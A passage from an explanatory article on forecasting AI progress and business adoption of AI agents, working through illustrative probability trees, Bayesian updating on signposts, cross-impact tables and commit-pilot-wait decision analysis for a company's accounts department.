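Agents therefore pass both gates with a probability of about 0.55. Suppose adoption is then high with a probability of 0.60, because liability or cost may still hold companies back. If agents fail either gate, suppose the probability is 0.10, because some companies will delegate work too early. The chance of high adoption is:

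0.5475 × 0.60 + 0.4525 × 0.10 = 0.37

The chance of low adoption in 2029 is 63%, and more than half of that comes from the branch where AI keeps improving. Low adoption would therefore be weak evidence of a plateau, raising its probability only from 25% to 33%.

### Which assumption matters more

Suppose a colleague thinks a plateau is more likely and moves 0.15 of probability from continued progress to the plateau. The chance of passing the gates falls to 0.48 and the chance of high adoption to 0.34. Another colleague keeps the original probabilities for the capability branches but lowers the chance that companies delegate work once agents pass the gates from 0.60 to 0.30. The chance of high adoption then falls to 0.21.

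The adoption assumption matters more here. The shift towards a plateau affects adoption only through the gates, and each step weakens the effect. Moving 0.15 of probability towards a plateau lowers the chance of passing the gates by 0.07, which lowers the chance of high adoption by 0.03. Lowering the adoption assumption from 0.60 to 0.54 would have had the same effect on high adoption.

Other inputs could reverse this result. Suppose the company's advisers agree that the 0.60 adoption probability lies between 0.55 and 0.65, but their estimates for a plateau range from 0.10 to 0.60, with any increase taken from the probability of continued progress. Varying the adoption probability then moves the final answer only from 0.35 to 0.40, while varying the plateau probability moves it from 0.41 to 0.30. A forecaster should vary each input across the range that informed people defend, because halving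 every input would make the well-understood ones look more important than they are.

The answer also depends on the definition of high adoption. If it required only that 70% of large organisations were scaling agents, companies could reach it with supervised agents, and 0.10 would be far too low a probability if agents fail a gate. With illustrative probabilities of 0.80 if agents pass the gates and 0.60 if they don't, the overall probability of high adoption rises to 0.71, and the shift towards a plateau lowers it by only about 0.01. Two forecasters who disagree about AI could therefore give almost the same forecast for the McKinsey figure.

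### Gates that agents pass together

The tree treats the two gates as one event because their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Suppose agents have a 0.5 chance of passing the reliability gate and a 0.4 chance of passing the memory gate. If the two were independent, the chance of passing both would be 0.20. But an agent that can recognise its own mistakes is probably better at learning from them. If agents that pass the reliability gate have a 0.7 chance of passing the memory gate, the chance of passing both is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

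Because the overall chance for memory is still 0.4, that choice also means that agents that fail the reliability gate can pass the memory gate only 10% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.5). A forecaster who finds 10% too low has to change the 0.7 or the 0.4. Dependence also lowers the chance that agents pass at least one gate, from 0.70 to 0.55. Assuming independence would therefore make a company too optimistic if it could profit from either gate alone, and too pessimistic if it needs both.

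People also make the opposite mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future with both events also includes the break. Likewise, a plateau is at least as probable as a story in which investors panic, data centres stand empty and AI stops improving, even if the story seems more likely.

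A simple check catches some of these errors. If an adviser gives agents a 0.55 chance of passing the gates, and high adoption a 0.60 chance if they do, the adviser's overall chance of high adoption must be at least 0.33 (0.55 × 0.60). *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked for conditional forecasts and used software to prompt people to revise answers that failed this check.

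Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, extends this to many events. The forecaster lists the events, gives each a probability, and asks how that probability would change if each of the others happened. The table adds a third event, insurers agreeing to cover errors made by unsupervised agents.

| What we know | Chance that agents pass the reliability gate | Chance that agents pass the memory gate | Chance that insurers offer cover |
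|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Agents pass the reliability gate | – | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Agents pass the memory gate | 0.88 | – | 0.50 |
| Insurers offer cover | 0.83 | 0.67 | – |

*All figures illustrative.*

The entries on either side of the diagonal must be consistent with each other. The probability that agents pass both gates is 0.35, so the probability of reliability given memory must be 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 0.88. An expert who answered 0.6 would contradict the 0.7 above it. The table shows which events tend to occur together, but not which causes which. For example, insurers may offer cover because agents have become reliable, or suppliers may improve reliability to satisfy insurers.

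If the three events were independent, the probability of all three happening would be 0.06. The pairwise probabilities in the table imply only that it is between 0.15 and 0.20, so the forecaster has to estimate the exact figure separately. McCaslin and colleagues did this for four yes-or-no questions by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers. This method captures every dependence between the questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added question.

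The Government Office for Science describes these relationships in words, noting, for example, that more capable AI would probably come with less public access to the best models, weaker security and less cooperation between countries. A company can start with the direction of each relationship and put numbers only on the pairs that could change its decision.

### Updating on a signpost

When news arrives, the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each branch. The forecaster multiplies each branch's old probability (the prior) by the chance of seeing that news if the branch is correct (the likelihood), then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities (the posteriors) add up to one.

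For a finer view of AI progress, we can use Hobbs and colleagues' four scenarios. Suppose the signpost is that two models reach 80% time horizons of at least 50 hours on the same set of tasks by the end of 2027.

| Scenario | Prior | Chance of the signpost | Product | Posterior if it appears | Posterior if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Slows | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
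| Continues | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.245 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Accelerates | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.480 | 1 | 1 |

*All figures illustrative.*

The 0.05 for a stall allows for a faulty test. If the signpost appears, a stall becomes very unlikely, but acceleration is still less likely than steady progress, which would probably have produced the signpost too. If the signpost doesn't appear, the chance of a stall nearly doubles. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the same effect among people worried about AI, who would worry less if several years passed without certain dangerous abilities appearing. A company should put the deadline for each signpost in its calendar, since there will be no announcement when one fails to appear.

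The forecaster then carries the new probabilities through the rest of the tree. If agents have chances of 0.15, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90 of passing both gates in the four scenarios, high adoption again has a probability of 0.37 before the news. This rises to 0.45 if the signpost appears and falls to 0.30 if it doesn't. The calculation assumes that the signpost changes only the probabilities of the scenarios, not the chances of passing the gates within each one. But long and reliable software work is also direct evidence about reliability, so the forecaster should probably raise those chances too.

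### Finding questions worth asking

A striking event is a poor signpost if it almost never happens, and a common event is a poor one if it wouldn't change anyone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues measure both properties at once, as the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer to a question removes on average:

share removed = (H before − average H after) / H before

H is the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

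In our tree, the 50-hour signpost removes only 1.8% of the uncertainty about high adoption. Learning whether agents have passed the two gates removes 22%, about twelve times as much. A company that reads every announcement about new models but never tests an agent on its own invoices is therefore watching the less informative fork. However, companies learn about the gates later than they learn about the signpost.

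McCaslin and colleagues looked for informative questions about a very different outcome, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the extinction risk, and arranged them by date in a small conditional tree. The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precisely worded questions, and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk would change if it happened.

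Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The best question from the interviews, regardless of its resolution date, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best one from the platforms.

The ninefold advantage is probably overstated. The same eight superforecasters helped screen the 75 questions before rating the finalists, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. With so few raters, one person's strong opinion could also raise a question's average. The measure also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. Still, asking experts what would change their minds costs little, and a company can try it with a handful of questions.

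Interviewees in the study tended to name dramatic, unlikely events instead of duller, likelier ones. The screening, which allowed about a minute per question, predicted the later ratings poorly. One question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half ranked second among the specialists' questions for 2030. A company should therefore keep a few signposts that seem unpromising at first.

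Different people also find different signposts informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harm, while the worried group cared more about research on making AI safe. In a company, an engineer may want to see an agent's error rate, while the finance director wants to see a competitor save money, so the list of signposts needs both. People may also disagree about which forks belong on the tree. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's model, but notes that people who disagree often see the world differently, so changing the numbers may not be enough.

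A company can collect the answers with conditional pairs, as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) does for four of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. For each pair, forecasters give the probability of the outcome if an event happens and the probability if it doesn't.

### Strong and weak signposts

The Government Office for Science advises planners to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards. The forecaster judges a possible signpost by comparing its probability on two branches. If it has a 70% chance of appearing on the first branch and a 5% chance on the second, seeing it multiplies the odds of the first branch against the second by 14. If the two chances are nearly equal, seeing it barely changes the odds.

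| Fork | Possible signpost by the end of 2027 | Chance on the first branch | Chance on the second branch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls or continues | Two models reach 80% horizons of 50 hours on the same tasks | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14 |
| Progress stalls or continues | A new model tops a public leaderboard | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Progress continues or accelerates | The doubling time shrinks in three successive updates | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
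| Progress continues or accelerates | AI does over half of a leading developer's research tasks | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Agents fail or pass the reliability gate | Independent audits at several companies find that agents get 99% of unchecked half-day jobs right | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Agents fail or pass the reliability gate | Suppliers advertise 99% accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Agents fail or pass the memory gate | After six months, agents make a third fewer errors than fresh copies | 0.15 | 0.75 | 5 |
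| Agents fail or pass the memory gate | Context windows grow tenfold | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Companies hold back or delegate | Insurers cover unsupervised agents at ordinary prices | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Companies hold back or delegate | More than 50% of large organisations are scaling agents in McKinsey's 2027 survey | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

*All probabilities illustrative.*

The signposts with ratios near 1 are weak because they are likely on both branches. The leader on a leaderboard can change even when progress has nearly stopped, since a developer can gain a point by tuning a model to the test. Suppliers will advertise accuracy even if their agents can't work unsupervised, and context windows will probably grow even if agents don't learn from experience. The McKinsey result is also likely on both branches, since it counts supervised agents and both growth curves fitted to McKinsey's first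 two surveys reach about 50% or more in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues call the share of AI research done by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability, and suggest that planners revisit any assumption of slow progress if that share passes 50%. But they also note that keeping up the current pace may require more automation. A high share is therefore good evidence against a stall but poor evidence for acceleration. Most of the data also come from developers, who have an interest in reporting high numbers.

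Forecasters can multiply the ratios of several signposts only if each one adds separate evidence. Suppose the 50-hour signpost appears, with a ratio of 14, and a general capability index also rises sharply, with a ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios would shift the odds against a stall by a factor of 140. But both results probably come from the same few models, and an error in one may affect the other. Giving the second signpost a ratio of only 2 produces a combined factor of 28, which is more realistic and still makes a stall unlikely.

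### Commit, pilot or wait

Suppose a company is considering rebuilding its accounts department around agents that work alone, and the project succeeds only if agents pass both gates. If the company commits now, it pays $10 million and earns $25 million on success. It can instead run a pilot for $3 million and spend another $8 million only if agents pass both gates, but the delay reduces the earnings to $22 million. If it waits, it pays nothing and earns nothing.

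| Choice | Agents pass both gates | Agents fail a gate | Average at a probability of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 15 | −10 | 3.7 |
| Pilot first | 11 | −3 | 4.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Net gain in millions of dollars. All figures illustrative.*

If p is the probability that agents pass both gates, committing is worth 25p − 10 on average and the pilot is worth 14p − 3. The pilot beats waiting when p is above 3/14, or about 0.21. Committing beats the pilot when p is above 7/11, or about 0.64.

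The company can therefore leave some disagreements unresolved. The colleague who expects a plateau puts p at 0.48 instead of 0.55, but the pilot is still the best choice. If the company knew which branch it was on, it would wait in a plateau (p = 0.15), run the pilot under continued progress (0.60) and commit in a breakthrough (0.90). The 50-hour signpost would raise p to 0.70, which would favour committing only if the news came early enough for the company to earn the full $25 million.

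A company that knew in advance whether agents would pass the gates would commit only when they would, earning 0.55 × $15 million, or about $8.2 million, on average. That is $3.5 million more than the pilot earns, so a better forecast is worth at most $3.5 million.

A staged investment like the pilot is valuable because it gives the company the right to continue without the obligation. But the calculation assumes the pilot's result is always correct. If the result is wrong one time in ten, in either direction, the company will sometimes abandon a good project or spend $8 million on a bad one. The pilot's average value then falls from $4.7 million to $3.5 million, slightly below the $3.7 million from committing without it. A small trial on easy invoices may be this unreliable, and therefore worth less than committing without a trial.

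The pilot also has to test whatever the project depends on. Suppose a wholesaler faces the same costs and earnings, but its project pays off only if adoption among other companies is high. Committing loses $0.7 million on average. A pilot that only shows whether agents have passed the gates loses about $0.2 million, because adoption may stay low even if they have. Waiting is better than either. If the wholesaler could hold back the $8 million until it had seen whether adoption was high, and still earn $22 million, the staged plan would gain $2.2 million. In practice, the longer delay would probably reduce that gain.

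### Choosing without probabilities

Managers who don't trust any value of p can compare regrets instead. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same case.

| Choice | Regret if agents pass both gates | Regret if agents fail a gate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot first | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 15 | 0 | 15 |

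*Millions of dollars. All figures illustrative.*

The pilot for the accounts department has the smallest maximum regret, so the company can choose it without assigning any probabilities. It is also the best choice on average for any p between 0.21 and 0.64, a range wide enough that people who disagree strongly about AI can still agree on the pilot.

The regret rule has weaknesses of its own. A company following it would run the pilot even if agents had a 5% chance of passing the gates, when the pilot loses $2.3 million on average. The rule also depends on the pilot being accurate. If a faulty pilot led the company to abandon a project that would have worked, the company would lose $3 million instead of gaining $15 million, a regret of $18 million. Committing would then have the smallest maximum regret. And anyone who wants to justify more spending can add a catastrophe to the table, such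 as a rival using agents to drive the company out of business. Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of the argument that governments should always prepare for the worst, since extreme risks can justify almost any amount of spending.

Some spending makes sense on every branch. For governments, Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with expertise and the ability to test AI systems, which are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. A company could similarly write down how its processes work, make its data searchable and build a set of test cases from its own work. It also needs to control what each agent can access from the start. These steps help with today's supervised agents and make a later pilot more accurate. Cutting recruitment in the expectation that agents will soon do the work makes sense only on some branches, so that decision can wait for results from the company's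 own departments.

The tree also leaves out events that nobody listed. The Government Office for Science suggests testing plans against policies that fail, trends that stop and events that nobody expects. The accounts department, for example, could ask what would happen if its supplier withdrew the model halfway through the rebuild. If nobody could send invoices for a month, the company needs a second supplier or staff who still know the work, whatever the value of p.

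Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, but warn against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones, and none of them dramatically changed policy on its own. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has passed them. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by having each signpost trigger a recalculation and a meeting within two weeks. At the meeting, managers review the old probabilities alongside the new ones and decide whether to release the $8 million.
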